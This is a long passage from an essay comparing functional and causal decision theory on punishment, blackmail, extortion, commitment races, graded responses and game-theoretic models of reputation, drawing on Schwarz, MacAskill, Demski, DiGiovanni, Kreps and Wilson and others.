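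Giving B a desire to punish would work, but it changes the game. The −6 was supposed to include everything B cares about, and punishing is still a loss by the payoffs B started with. Once B wants to punish, its threat becomes what Schelling called a warning, which a CDT agent can make as well as anyone. Schwarz similarly suggests a causal reasoner with a vengeful streak. The comparison with belief is also questionable, since evidence bears on whether a belief is true, but a desire's usefulness doesn't show that its object is worth having. MacIntosh can reply that this is no objection for followers of Hume, who think no desire is irrational in itself. Kavka would call much the same change in desires self-corruption.

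### How functional decision theory differs from the 1984 view

One of Schwarz's complaints about the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares was that it did not mention Gauthier, whose earlier view FDT closely resembles. On both views, B may be right to punish, even though this leaves it with −6 instead of −5, because something connected with the punishment made A less likely to defect. For Gauthier, this was B's earlier intention to punish, which A detected and responded to through ordinary cause and effect. For FDT, it is the output of B's decision procedure, which A predicted.

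If B had never thought about being wronged, it would have no intention to carry out, and Gauthier's argument would not apply. An FDT agent in B's position might still punish A, even if it had never made or planned a threat, because A could have predicted its response from knowing how it makes decisions.

The two views give the same answer if A reads B's intentions and B can sincerely intend only what it expects to do. B's expectation is then a prediction of its own decision procedure, and A learns this prediction by reading B's intention. For the same reason, an FDT agent would normally drink the toxin.

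FDT also avoids the reversion problem, because an FDT agent gives the same answer before and after a defection, but only because it doesn't update on the defection. Gauthier changed his mind because he thought, in 1994, that a rational agent had to take account of its threat having failed. An FDT agent takes account of the chance of failure when it evaluates a policy, and then follows the policy even if the threat fails.

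### The one-dollar blackmailer

Schwarz thinks FDT makes "insane" recommendations. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and that avoiding it is no longer one of your options.

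As in the mechanical blackmail problem, whether an FDT agent pays depends on how often the blackmailer errs. If exposure would cost $1,000,000, the agent refuses only if the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects it to pay is below one in a million. The smaller the demand, the more accurately the blackmailer must predict for FDT and CDT to disagree. This makes the example less relevant to ordinary life, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, because he can stipulate as accurate a predictor as he likes.

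One defender of FDT, whose argument a reader passed on to Schwarz, argues that you can't be sure you are the real victim. You might instead be a hypothetical version of the victim whose response the blackmailer is considering, and if you refuse, you are probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He also accepts that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

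### The bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, presents a case with higher stakes. You have to take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box, which will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because they predicted that you would take the right box, and would have put no bomb in either box if they had predicted the left one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did.

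CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, but an FDT agent takes the left box and burns. The policy of taking the left box saves it $100 almost every time and kills it in one out of a trillion trillion cases. FDT therefore recommends this policy to anyone for whom such a death is less than 10^26 times as bad as losing $1.

MacAskill uses the case to defend a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each of its options will bring should choose the one that brings the most. B is in this position after a defection, when its policy has already failed to deter A. Probably the strongest argument for letting the defection pass is that an FDT agent that punishes at this point makes itself worse off and benefits no one.

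Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique. He compares the person who sees the bomb to a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favor, and the loss doesn't show that the bet was bad. In his view, a decision problem should include how people get into it, and we should judge a policy by how well it does across everything that might have happened. Nearly everyone with a policy of taking the left box finds no bomb in it, so it is misleading to look only at the one who does.

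The comparison with gambling is missing an important feature of the case, since the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live, while a gambler who has lost has no choice left to make. The person is more like a gambler who owes money that nobody can collect, and the dispute is over whether such a gambler should pay. Demski's argument does show that the FDT agent is not simply confused. Before seeing the boxes, most people would probably accept a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death to save $100, and they run far greater risks whenever they cross a road. The two sides disagree about whether a plan that was worth adopting gives someone a reason to follow it after it has gone wrong.

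The example is also persuasive partly because burning to death is horrifying. Guaranteed Payoffs applies equally to a loss of 1 in the punishment game, where the policy that leads to that loss can save 5 on most occasions. A person could be sure what to do in the bomb case but much less sure what B should do.

Other commenters reply that you might be the predictor's simulation, in which case taking the left box might save the real person. This gives you a reason to take the left box only if you care what happens to the real person. Someone who cares only about the individual now making the choice would take the right box, because the choice makes no difference to them if they are the simulation, and the left box will kill them if they are real. Before knowing which of the two they were, the same person would have wanted to be bound to take the left box, but they were not bound.

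MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no minus sign wherever ours shows one. The calculator is doing the same sums in a different notation if people there use the sign in the opposite way, but different sums if they use it as we do. Nothing in the machine itself determines which. If the same is true of a person and a predictor, then nothing determines what FDT recommends. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 essay, repeats the objection, and a commenter on it replies that notation doesn't matter as long as working out one answer helps you work out the other. Demski admits that the question of what counts as the same algorithm is a serious difficulty, but thinks CDT would face it too if it had to advise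 agents who knew they were computations.

### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that its followers get more of what they want. Whether this is true depends on what one counts. Suppose an FDT agent and a CDT agent each play the punishment game against 100 responsive opponents who predict the agent's choice correctly 90 percent of the time.

| | FDT agent | CDT agent |
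|---|---|---|
| Opponents who defect | 10 | 90 |
| Payoff from each defection | −6 | −5 |
| Total payoff | −60 | −450 |

Nobody disputes these figures. If we compare only agents facing a defection, the CDT agent does better by 1 each time. If we compare totals, the FDT agent does better by 390, because it faces far fewer defections. Schwarz makes the same point about blackmail. He agrees that the totals would matter to an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. But he would judge which choices are rational by comparing how agents do in a wide range of problems, regardless of how they came to face them. He admits he can't prove this is the better test.

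Which disposition earns more in total also depends on the problems an agent faces. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. You again choose between an opaque box and both boxes, but now the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this new problem, so people who would take one box in the original get $1,000, and people who would take two get $1,001,000. If you faced each problem once, with perfect predictors, you would get a total of $1,001,000 as a one-boxer in the original and $1,002,000 as a two-boxer.

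Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. Newcomb's Revenge isn't fair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to think it less fair than Newcomb's problem, where a predictor also rewards people for having a certain disposition. A reader replied that people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging their character, whereas nobody goes around punishing the trustworthy. That seems a good answer about how often such cases occur. Schwarz responded that real people also care about integrity, about one another and about punishing unfairness, so many everyday cases that look like Newcomb's problem may not be examples of it.

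They also disagree about fairness in another of Schwarz's examples. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable, and you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent has the child, because if FDT recommended against it, the agent would probably never have been born. A CDT agent stays childless and is happier. In *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 1*, Heighn objects that the example is rigged because the father follows FDT whatever theory the child follows. If the father shared the child's theory, FDT agents would be miserable, but most CDT agents would never be born. Heighn later adds, in *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 3*, that the original version penalizes people for following FDT, not for any decision it leads them to make.

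MacAskill thinks the argument about results conflates which act is right with which kind of agent it is best to be. He agrees with the Stanford Encyclopedia that these questions can have different answers under CDT, so that the best disposition sometimes produces a wrong act. He adds that the best procedure for a real agent would be a collection of rough rules rather than CDT or FDT, because calculating everything would take far too long.

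Demski replies that a good theory should not separate the two questions in this way, because the best procedure ought to recommend the best acts. He also points out that if agents could choose a decision procedure for problems they had yet to face, CDT agents would often choose FDT, while FDT agents would keep their own theory. Supporters of FDT may find this the most persuasive consideration, since a CDT agent in B's place would give something up to become an agent that punishes. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* answers that this argument is circular. If someone rewards people for having an irrational disposition, then having one is beneficial, and CDT agents can say so without contradiction. Each theory also does best if we count only the kind of benefit that is relevant under that theory.

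Another essay from 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, tries to reconcile the two sides. (LessWrong is the forum that hosts much of the discussion of FDT.) Both sides agree that it would be good to bind oneself before meeting a predictor. The essay therefore suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who kept it would act as an FDT agent does, even with the bomb, but would not have to claim that taking the left box was rational and could instead see it as loyalty to their past self.

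Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent could bind itself to a plan. But he thinks an agent bound this way makes no decision when the time comes and simply carries out the plan. He also doubts that we should bind ourselves to taking one box, since we don't know whether we are more likely to face Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge.

If B committed itself to punishing before A made its prediction, B will punish regardless of which side of the dispute is right. The disagreement matters in practice only if B committed itself later or never did. A CDT agent that commits itself today can influence only later predictions, so it has no reason to extend the commitment to opponents who have already made theirs. An FDT agent would include those opponents if their predictions were accurate. The essay argues that this difference hardly matters for humans, because nobody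 has been predicting them closely enough to tell the two policies apart.

Demski judges success by which plan has the highest expected payoff, as assessed before the problem begins. This standard is clearest when only one player makes choices and chance determines the rest. The player then picks the plan that is best at the outset, even if it doesn't meet Selten's requirement of also being best at every later point. Demski says the standard doesn't settle what to do in games with several players. We have applied it to the punishment game only by treating A as a fixed mechanism that predicts B and responds. But A can also have a policy, and if A resolved to defect whatever it predicted, and B could tell, punishing would no longer be B's best policy.

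## Telling deterrence from extortion when both sides can commit

Defenders of FDT often say it recommends both punishing people who wrong you and not giving in to threats. But a vow to punish is itself a threat. If A should ignore threats, it seems A should ignore B's vow and defect.

Ellsberg treated blackmail and deterrence as the same activity, coercion, and used one payoff table for both. In that table the target resists or complies, and the threatener punishes or accepts. B's vow fits the table with A as the target, who complies by cooperating and resists by defecting.

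A robbery also fits the punishment game, with B as the target. Suppose A can attach a bomb to B's shop, set to go off unless B pays. If A stays at home, both get 0. If A plants the bomb and B pays 5, A is left with 4 after the cost of the bomb, and B with −5. If B refuses, the explosion leaves A with −2 and B with −6. These are the payoffs of the punishment game, with planting the bomb as defection and refusing to pay as punishment. So for B, "punish defection" and "don't pay robbers" are the same advice. The hard part is explaining why A shouldn't follow that advice when B makes the threat.

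FDT's formula contains the values of outcomes and the ways in which other events depend on the agent's procedure, but not who started the quarrel or what anyone deserves. Under FDT, a robber's threat can therefore differ from a victim's vow only in the payoffs or the dependencies. Stuart Armstrong (2013) asked for such a difference in *Duller blackmail definitions* because people who design decision theories want agents that resist blackmail but can still negotiate.

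### Harm below a default

Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion by comparison with a default, which is what happens if the threatener makes no threat. A threat counts as extortion when

- surrender is the best outcome for the threatener,
- surrender leaves the target worse off than the default,
- carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than the default, and worse off than backing down, and
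- carrying out the threat leaves the target worse off than the default.

A seller who threatens to walk away from a sale doesn't meet the last condition, because the buyer ends up where they started.

In the robbery, A stays at home by default and both get 0. If B pays, A gets 4, its best outcome, and B gets −5. If there is an explosion, A gets −2 and B gets −6. The robbery therefore correctly counts as extortion.

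Whether B's vow is extortion depends on which default we choose. If the default is the peaceful state in which both have 0, A loses nothing by cooperating and the vow is not extortion. But without the vow, A would have defected and B would not have retaliated, so we could also take (4, −5) as the default. Compared with that, A's cooperation gives B its best outcome and lowers A's payoff by 4. Carrying out the threat would lower A's payoff from 4 to −2 and B's from −5 to −6. The vow then meets every condition for extortion, even though B would be the victim of the defection it deters.

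Richard Kennaway, a commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post, thought the default was objectively the state of things before the negotiation. On this view, a blackmailer takes that state away, while a seller only adds an option to it. Kennaway also described blackmail as leaving the target worse off than if nobody had made the threat, whether or not the target yields. Both descriptions count the robber's threat as blackmail, but only the second counts the vow. A can keep the 0 it started with by cooperating, but would have had 4 if B had made no threat.

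The same ambiguity is often central to real disputes. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the Cuban missile crisis as an example. The Americans saw a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviets thought the default allowed countries to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Armstrong thinks that norms often settle the default, and that agreeing on one matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust to it. This may be good advice for people who share norms, but it means that an FDT agent must get the default from somewhere other than FDT.

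### Fair shares

Another proposal is that extortion is a demand for more than a fair share. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, since a payment leaves both sides better off than the threatened harm would. Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Armstrong's post, used this to explain why one should refuse blackmail. Suppose two people would both be embarrassed if their letters came out. Destroying the letters benefits both, and the obvious split is for each to keep their own benefit. If one of them asks for money to destroy the letters, that person wants more than this share. An agent that always insists on a fair share would refuse to pay, without needing a separate rule about blackmail.

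In the robbery, the obvious division is no explosion and no payment, which is better than an explosion by 2 for A and 6 for B. The robber's demand changes these gains to 6 for A and 1 for B, so B may refuse it as unfair. B's vow to punish defection is fair because it protects the same peaceful outcome. Most people would want both of these answers.

But it depends on choosing the right default from which to measure fairness. Suppose the players can transfer payoffs to each other, and we divide the gains from avoiding the explosion, which total 8, equally. Each player would gain 4, leaving A with 2 and B with −2. B would then owe the robber 2 because an explosion hurts B more. We can avoid this result by saying that the robber had no right to plant the bomb, but that again means choosing a default. *Extortion and trade negotiations* also separates extortion from unfairness, since one can extort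 fair treatment from someone. On some views of the default, many boycotts of the civil rights era did so.

Yudkowsky accepted in the 2013 discussion that this problem was unsolved. Armstrong had imagined someone who owns the only object that can save a civilization and will not sell it for less than 99.9 percent of the civilization's value. Yudkowsky called this a problem of dividing the gains from trade, and said that nobody yet knew what a fair division was in general.

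### Threats that exist only because they work

Yudkowsky's own test for blackmail is whether the blackmailer would bother to threaten a person who ignores threats. If publishing the letters would leave the blackmailer worse off, he wouldn't. The test doesn't require a default or a standard of fairness. An FDT agent can apply it because it concerns only payoffs and how one side's choice depends on the other's.

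The robber's threat fits the description. If B never pays, planting the bomb gives A −2 instead of 0, so A doesn't plant it. But B's vow fits too. If A defects whatever B would do, punishing gives B −6 instead of −5, so B has no reason to make the vow. Each threatener makes the threat only because they expect it to work. B would gain 5 by being known to ignore robbers, and A would gain 4 by being known to ignore vows.

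Yudkowsky makes the same point in a passage quoted by *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), arguing that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since it could always behave like one. The example is a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, Nuke, which gives both players −100. A bully might threaten to press Nuke unless the other player cooperates while the bully defects. Threatening a rock is pointless, so an agent shouldn't make itself responsive to such threats.

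A rock's behavior depends on how one describes the situation. A rock that owned B's shop would never pay to have a bomb removed, so a robber would leave it alone and it would get 0. But if A stole from the shop, the rock would do nothing and get −5. Comparing B to a rock therefore supports refusing to pay robbers but not vowing to punish thieves. A rock in A's position might lie still, which amounts to cooperating, or have "defect" written on it, so choosing between these rocks is another way of choosing a default.

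*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* answers Yudkowsky with a bully who nukes even rocks, so that nobody can gain by turning into one. The bully accepts the occasional loss because its other victims keep surrendering. An FDT agent in B's position can't easily call this irrational, because it also punishes opponents who could never have been deterred, and for the same reason: the policy works on enough of the others.

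### When neither side will adapt

B's case for punishing depends on A looking at B's policy and adapting to it, but A can hope for the same from B. If A commits to defecting regardless of B's policy, and B sees this and adapts to it, B does not punish and A gets 4. The table gives the payoffs (A's first) for each combination of holding firm and adapting.

| | B punishes every defection | B spares opponents who would defect anyway |
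|---|---|---|
| A defects whatever B would do | (−2, −6) | (4, −5) |
| A cooperates if it expects punishment | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that people who expect smart agents to avoid such conflicts tend to overlook this symmetry. These people recommend committing to a fair policy and expect the other side to respond sensibly to it. But they don't let their own policy depend on the other side's, because that would make them exploitable, and the other side may reason the same way.

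Each side should hold firm if enough of its opponents would adapt to its policy. If B spares opponents who would defect anyway, players who look at its policy will decide to defect regardless, and B gets −5. Its calculation is then the same as for precommitment, so B should punish everyone if more than 1/6 of the players in A's position would adapt to its policy. If a share t of the players in B's position would adapt to A, defecting regardless is worth 4t − 2(1 − t) to A, which is better than the 0 from cooperating when t is above 1/3.

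Suppose each side thinks that half of its possible opponents will adapt. A then expects 1 from defecting regardless, while B expects −3 from punishing everyone and −5 from making exceptions. Both hold firm, so when they meet, A gets −2 and B gets −6, though neither has miscalculated. The result depends on their prior beliefs, which they held before learning anything about each other. If A had been more pessimistic about B, they would have got (0, 0), and if B had been more pessimistic about A, they would have got (4, −5).

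The thresholds also don't depend on who wronged whom. B's is lower than A's because B risks losing 1 to save 5, while A risks losing 2 to gain 4. If punishing cost B 95, B's threshold would rise to 95 percent while A's stayed at 1/3, and the same reasoning would favour the wrongdoer.

Updatelessness lets an FDT agent punish after a defection, but it doesn't help here. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents who both ignore what they know of each other's demands are in effect playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each will drive straight on if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, and nothing guarantees that they start from the same beliefs.

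This creates a commitment race. Each side gains by fixing its policy before it learns the other's, because a player who waits can only adapt. Waiting would allow a better-informed choice, so both sides have an incentive to commit while they still know little. Even careful thought can be a disadvantage, regardless of who commits first in time, because an agent that works out its opponent's policy just by thinking about it may end up adapting to that policy.

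CDT agents can join the race to commit if they have some way to bind themselves, but those that can't are easy to exploit. In the case of the object that can save a civilization, Yudkowsky noted that a buyer who had visibly resolved to pay no more than 10 percent would get that price from a CDT seller, who would see no better option by then. But an unbound CDT agent in B's position never ends up in mutual punishment. It gets −5 from a committed defector, while an FDT agent that punishes gets −6. Holding firm lowers the FDT agent's payoff by only 1 in this game, but the loss would be very large if punishing lowered it by 95.

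Some defenders of FDT expect capable agents to converge on the same reasoning and therefore adopt compatible policies. DiGiovanni doubts this, because two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a whole decision procedure. They may model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or have learned to bargain against different kinds of opponent. They may also have to make important commitments long before they are good at making them. DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one, and objects only to treating this as certain.

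Another reply is that B's response should depend on why A is unresponsive. B could spare opponents who are unresponsive by nature, just as one would step out of the way of a rolling boulder, and punish those who made themselves unresponsive because they expected others to yield. Yielding to the second kind would encourage more of them. This rule removes A's motive for becoming unresponsive, provided that A expects B to follow it. But A can apply the same rule to B, because from A's side, B's vow to punish also looks like a commitment made to force A to yield.

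### Punishing some of the time

Yudkowsky and other defenders of FDT also recommend a graded response, which DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy. The agent demands a fair share and rejects unfair offers with a probability that depends on how unfair they are.

Suppose two players divide 12 chips. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The responder thinks 6 each is fair. If it accepts a split of 7 for the proposer and 5 for itself with probability just under 6/7, the proposer gets just under 7 × 6/7 = 6 chips on average, slightly less than it would have got by proposing an equal split.

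| Proposer keeps | Probability that the responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | just under 6/7 | just under 6 | about 4.3 |
| 8 | just under 6/8 | just under 6 | about 3 |
| 10 | just under 6/10 | just under 6 | about 1.2 |

The margin should grow with the demand, so that the proposer always does worse by asking for more. Rejecting every unfair offer would also discourage such offers, but the responder would get nothing whenever it received one.

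In the punishment game, the equivalent is for B to punish with a probability just over 2/3, the lowest that deters A. B can punish smaller wrongs less often. If an unpunished defection gave A only 1, and punishment still left A with −2, a probability just over 1/3 would be enough. In the robbery, B would refuse to pay with a probability just over 2/3, so the robber would expect to lose by planting the bomb.

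The graded response has an advantage when deterrence fails by accident, for example because A defected by mistake or misjudged what B would tolerate. If B always punishes, A gets −2 and B gets −6. If B punishes two-thirds of the time, A gets about 0 and B about −5.67 on average. This saves A 2 points but saves B only a third of a point, because B loses only 1 point by punishing. If B lost 95 points by punishing, the graded response would save B about 32 points on each mistake.

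The graded response is also meant to remove the incentive for commitment races. If B punishes at the same rate whether or not A has committed, A gains nothing by committing first. But this works only if A takes B's policy into account. If A committed earlier because it expected most players to give way, it will still defect, and B will still get −5.67 on average. DiGiovanni therefore thinks the Fair Policy solves the whole problem only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if everyone else adapts to those who do.

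A punishment probability just over 2/3 also works only if A is almost certain that B will follow through on the policy. If A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is bluffing and would never punish, B's policy has to call for punishment more than 74 percent of the time to deter A.

In the chip game, the rejection must also be final. Suppose the proposer can try a 7 to 5 split and then offer 6 each if the responder refuses. If the responder accepts the fair offer, the proposer averages nearly 6.9 chips and so does better by starting with the unfair one. To remove that incentive, the responder has to refuse some later offers, even when they are fair and the proposer has an honest reason for improving on the first.

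Randomizing doesn't settle the dispute between CDT and FDT either. Suppose B draws lots after a defection to decide whether to punish. If B is a CDT agent that hasn't bound itself to follow the result, it won't punish even when the result is to punish.

### When the parties disagree about what is fair

The graded response is most wasteful when both sides sincerely think they are in the right. Suppose the proposer in the chip game did most of the work and thinks it deserves 8 chips, while the responder still thinks 6 each is fair. Slightly more than a quarter of the time, both will end up with nothing. The responder could move its idea of fairness towards 8, but if it did this whenever someone insisted, proposers would gain by insisting.

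The same can happen in the punishment game. Suppose A believes that B owes it the 4 points, perhaps because B broke an earlier promise. A then regards (4, −5) as the fair outcome and B's vow as extortion, and can give a graded response of its own. When B punishes two-thirds of the time, B loses about 5.67 points on average each time A defects. If A cooperates slightly less than 2 times in 17 and defects the rest of the time, B gets just under −5 on average, so B gains nothing from its vow.

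With both policies in place, B punishes A in about 59 percent of games. A averages about 0, which it could have had by always cooperating, and B averages about −5, which it could have had by never punishing. Although both do better than the (−2, −6) they would get if neither ever gave way, A falls short of the 4 it thinks B owes it, and B still doesn't get the peace it wanted.

Yudkowsky has another proposal for agents whose ideas of fairness differ. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair and makes a series of concessions, each worse for itself and also slightly worse for the other side. Starting from 100 each, for example, an agent might accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. If their ideas of fairness are close enough, the agents will meet at an outcome that wastes a little but avoids a fight. Neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness, because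 the other side's concessions never make it better off.

DiGiovanni agrees that the procedure would work if both sides took part, but describes a case in which one might not. An AI called Friendly, which shares human values, faces one called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy wouldn't mind a fight very much and is confident that Friendly will back down. It also expects that if it agrees to the procedure, Friendly will no longer fear a costly conflict and will demand more, so it stays out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if it had expected Clippy to stay out, which may be harder than verifying most commitments.

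International disputes rarely have a clear blackmailer and a clear victim. *Iran and FDT*, a post written during a war between Iran and the United States, takes Iran as the closest real example of a state that never gives in to threats, and argues that the policy has served it badly. Iran's stubbornness deters less than it otherwise would because American administrations change every four to eight years, and a new one may convince itself that Iran will give in. Iran's opponents also have a stake in its nuclear programme and its regional allies, so they would not drop the dispute just because threats stopped working. The post argues that selective concessions can be better for both sides in such a conflict.

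This is one case, and nobody can count the threats that Iran's reputation may have prevented. A comment on the post denies that FDT recommends Iran's policy. According to the commenter, FDT advises refusing a threat only when the threatener can simulate you well and acts on the result, which almost never happens, and "Never give in" is the rule of a fictional society in Yudkowsky's stories. On this reading, FDT offers no general rule about threats, and an agent has to work out in each case how far its opponent's behaviour depends on its own. When both sides predict each other well and have both committed, the result depends on their prior beliefs.

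## Formal models of reputation: when a causal reasoner will punish

Suppose B plays the punishment game repeatedly, each time against a new player in A's position who has seen all of B's earlier moves. Punishing still gives B −6 instead of −5 in the current round, but it can cause later opponents to cooperate. CDT counts that benefit, so a CDT agent may punish. Whether it does depends on how many more rounds it expects and on what its opponents see and believe.

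### When there may always be another round

Let δ be B's discount factor, the weight B gives to a payoff one round later. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be another round at all. Suppose opponents cooperate as long as B has punished every defection so far, and that once B lets one pass, every later opponent defects. After a defection, B is choosing between

- punishing, which gives −6 now and 0 in every later round, and
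- letting it pass, which gives −5 now and −5 in every later round, or −5/(1 − δ) in total.

B gives up 1 now by punishing and saves 5δ/(1 − δ) later. This is at least as good as not punishing when 6(1 − δ) ≤ 5, or δ ≥ 1/6. If δ is the chance of another round, then δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of later rounds, and B does at least as well by punishing if that number is 0.2 or more.

This assumes that everyone hears about a failure to punish. If later opponents learn of only one failure in ten, letting a defection pass endangers the later rounds only one time in ten, and punishing saves 0.5δ/(1 − δ) on average. That makes up for the 1 point lost only when δ is at least 2/3, or when B expects at least two more rounds. More generally, let L again be B's loss from an unpunished defection and c the further cost of punishing it, and let v be the share of failures that become known. A CDT agent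 punishes when

δ ≥ c / (c + vL).

If punishing cost B 95, δ would have to be at least 0.95 even if every act were public, so B would have to expect at least 19 more rounds.

Results showing that repetition can support cooperation are called folk theorems because game theorists knew in the 1950s that it could, before anyone had published a proof. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who discount the future. If the players are patient enough and a technical condition holds, almost any feasible combination of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the worst the others could force on them. These equilibria are subgame-perfect, so they don't rely on empty threats.

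Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, extended the theorem to a lasting player who meets a series of one-off opponents. Their opening example has the same order of moves as the punishment game. The one-off player cooperates or cheats, and then the lasting player responds. One-off players cooperate because the lasting player would punish them at once, and the lasting player behaves well because of its stake in later rounds. If the one-off players in this example moved second, or at the same time, they would cheat in every round. For a patient B in the punishment game, the theorem allows any average payoff between −5 and 0.

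That range shows how little repetition alone determines. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) gives a condition for punishing in a game of this type, which with our payoffs again requires δ > 1/6. But the paper points out that the same game has an equilibrium in which everyone defects and B never punishes, whatever has happened before. The game also has equilibria in which B exempts, say, every hundredth opponent. A CDT agent has a reason to punish only if its opponents will respond to what they see, and the folk theorems do not determine whether they will.

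### When everyone knows which round is last

The argument for punishing fails if the number of rounds is fixed and known. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974, published in a journal in 1978) illustrates this with a chain store that has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If one opens, the store can share the market or start a price war. If the competitor stays out, the store gets 5 and the competitor gets 1. Sharing gives each 2, and a price war gives each 0.

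In the last town, a price war would cost the store 2 and deter no one, because no competitors remain. The store would therefore share the market, so the competitor opens a shop. Nothing the store does in the nineteenth town can change this, so it has no reason to fight there either, and the nineteenth competitor also opens a shop. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, and the store ends up with 40. If its competitors had expected it to fight in the first 17 towns and share in the last three, the first 17 would have stayed out and the store would have got 91. It would still have got 41 if it had needed to fight the first ten before the next seven stayed out.

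The same backward induction applies to the punishment game. With 20 rounds, every opponent defects and B lets every defection pass, for a total of −100. Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He argued that human rationality is limited and that people decide by routine and imagination as well as by reasoning, so they may follow the deterrence strategy even after understanding the argument against it.

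The argument also requires opponents to ignore a great deal of evidence. In *Lecture 9* of a game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) imagines a 1,000-round game in which the first 100 opponents all defected and the lasting player punished every one. By backward induction, the next opponent should still expect leniency, although that prediction has failed 100 times. Milgrom and Roberts attribute this to common knowledge. Every opponent knows that B prefers to let defections pass, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Opponents who are certain of this have no reason to revise their expectations, whatever B does.

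CDT does not by itself commit B to backward induction. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that players should treat such a game as a one-person decision problem and assign a subjective probability to every later choice. A CDT agent in B's position would then punish if the expected number of later defections prevented by punishing now was above 1/5. It would punish early on if it thought opponents simply expected its past behaviour to continue.

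Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, objected that the probabilities in this approach are ad hoc. If the opponents are rational too, we need to explain why B's past behaviour would influence them.

### A small doubt about the punisher

Kreps and Wilson's explanation is that opponents can't be quite sure what B wants. Suppose opponents think there is a small probability that B is vengeful, meaning that it gets −5 from punishing a defection and −6 from leaving it unpunished. Otherwise B is ordinary and has the usual payoffs. B knows which type it is, and every opponent sees all earlier moves.

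Adding 5 to B's payoffs and dividing A's by 6 turns the punishment game into the one Kreps and Wilson analyse. They find that with n rounds left, counting the current one, an opponent cooperates if the probability that B is vengeful is greater than (2/3)^n. The 2/3 is the probability of punishment needed to deter A in a single round. Since (2/3)^12 is about 0.8 percent and (2/3)^11 is about 1.2 percent, a 1 percent probability that B is vengeful deters every opponent while at least 12 rounds remain.

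| Initial probability that B is vengeful | All opponents cooperate while at least this many rounds remain | Ordinary B's expected total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6 | −25 |
| 1 percent | 12 | −55 |
| 0.1 percent | 18 | −85 |
| 1 in a million | 35 | −170 |
| 0 | never | −500 |

The doubt has such a large effect because an ordinary B has a reason to act as if it were vengeful. If it lets a defection pass, it proves that it is ordinary. Selten's argument then applies to the remaining rounds, and every later opponent defects. Early in a long game, B would lose far more from those defections than the 1 point it loses by punishing. So an ordinary B would punish. Its opponents can work this out, so they cooperate even though they are 99 percent sure that B is ordinary.

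Near the end, the ordinary B has less incentive to punish. If opponents start with a 1 percent probability that B is vengeful, an ordinary B would certainly punish a defection with 13 or more rounds left. With 12 left it would punish about 86 percent of the time, still enough to deter defection. The opponent with 11 rounds left puts the overall chance of punishment at about 58 percent and defects. If B doesn't punish, it gets −5 in every remaining round. If it does, the probability that it is vengeful rises from 1 to about 1.7 percent, and the next opponent cooperates one time in five. That saves B 1 point on average, exactly what it lost by punishing, so B is indifferent and can randomize. In this equilibrium it has to. If an ordinary B never punished at this stage, a single punishment would convince everyone that B was vengeful, and an ordinary B would then want to punish.

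Kreps and Wilson show that, apart from some technical exceptions, every equilibrium in which punishing never makes B look less vengeful follows this pattern. At every point B takes the action with the best consequences from then on, as CDT recommends. B needs no commitment and never has to disregard a defection it has seen.

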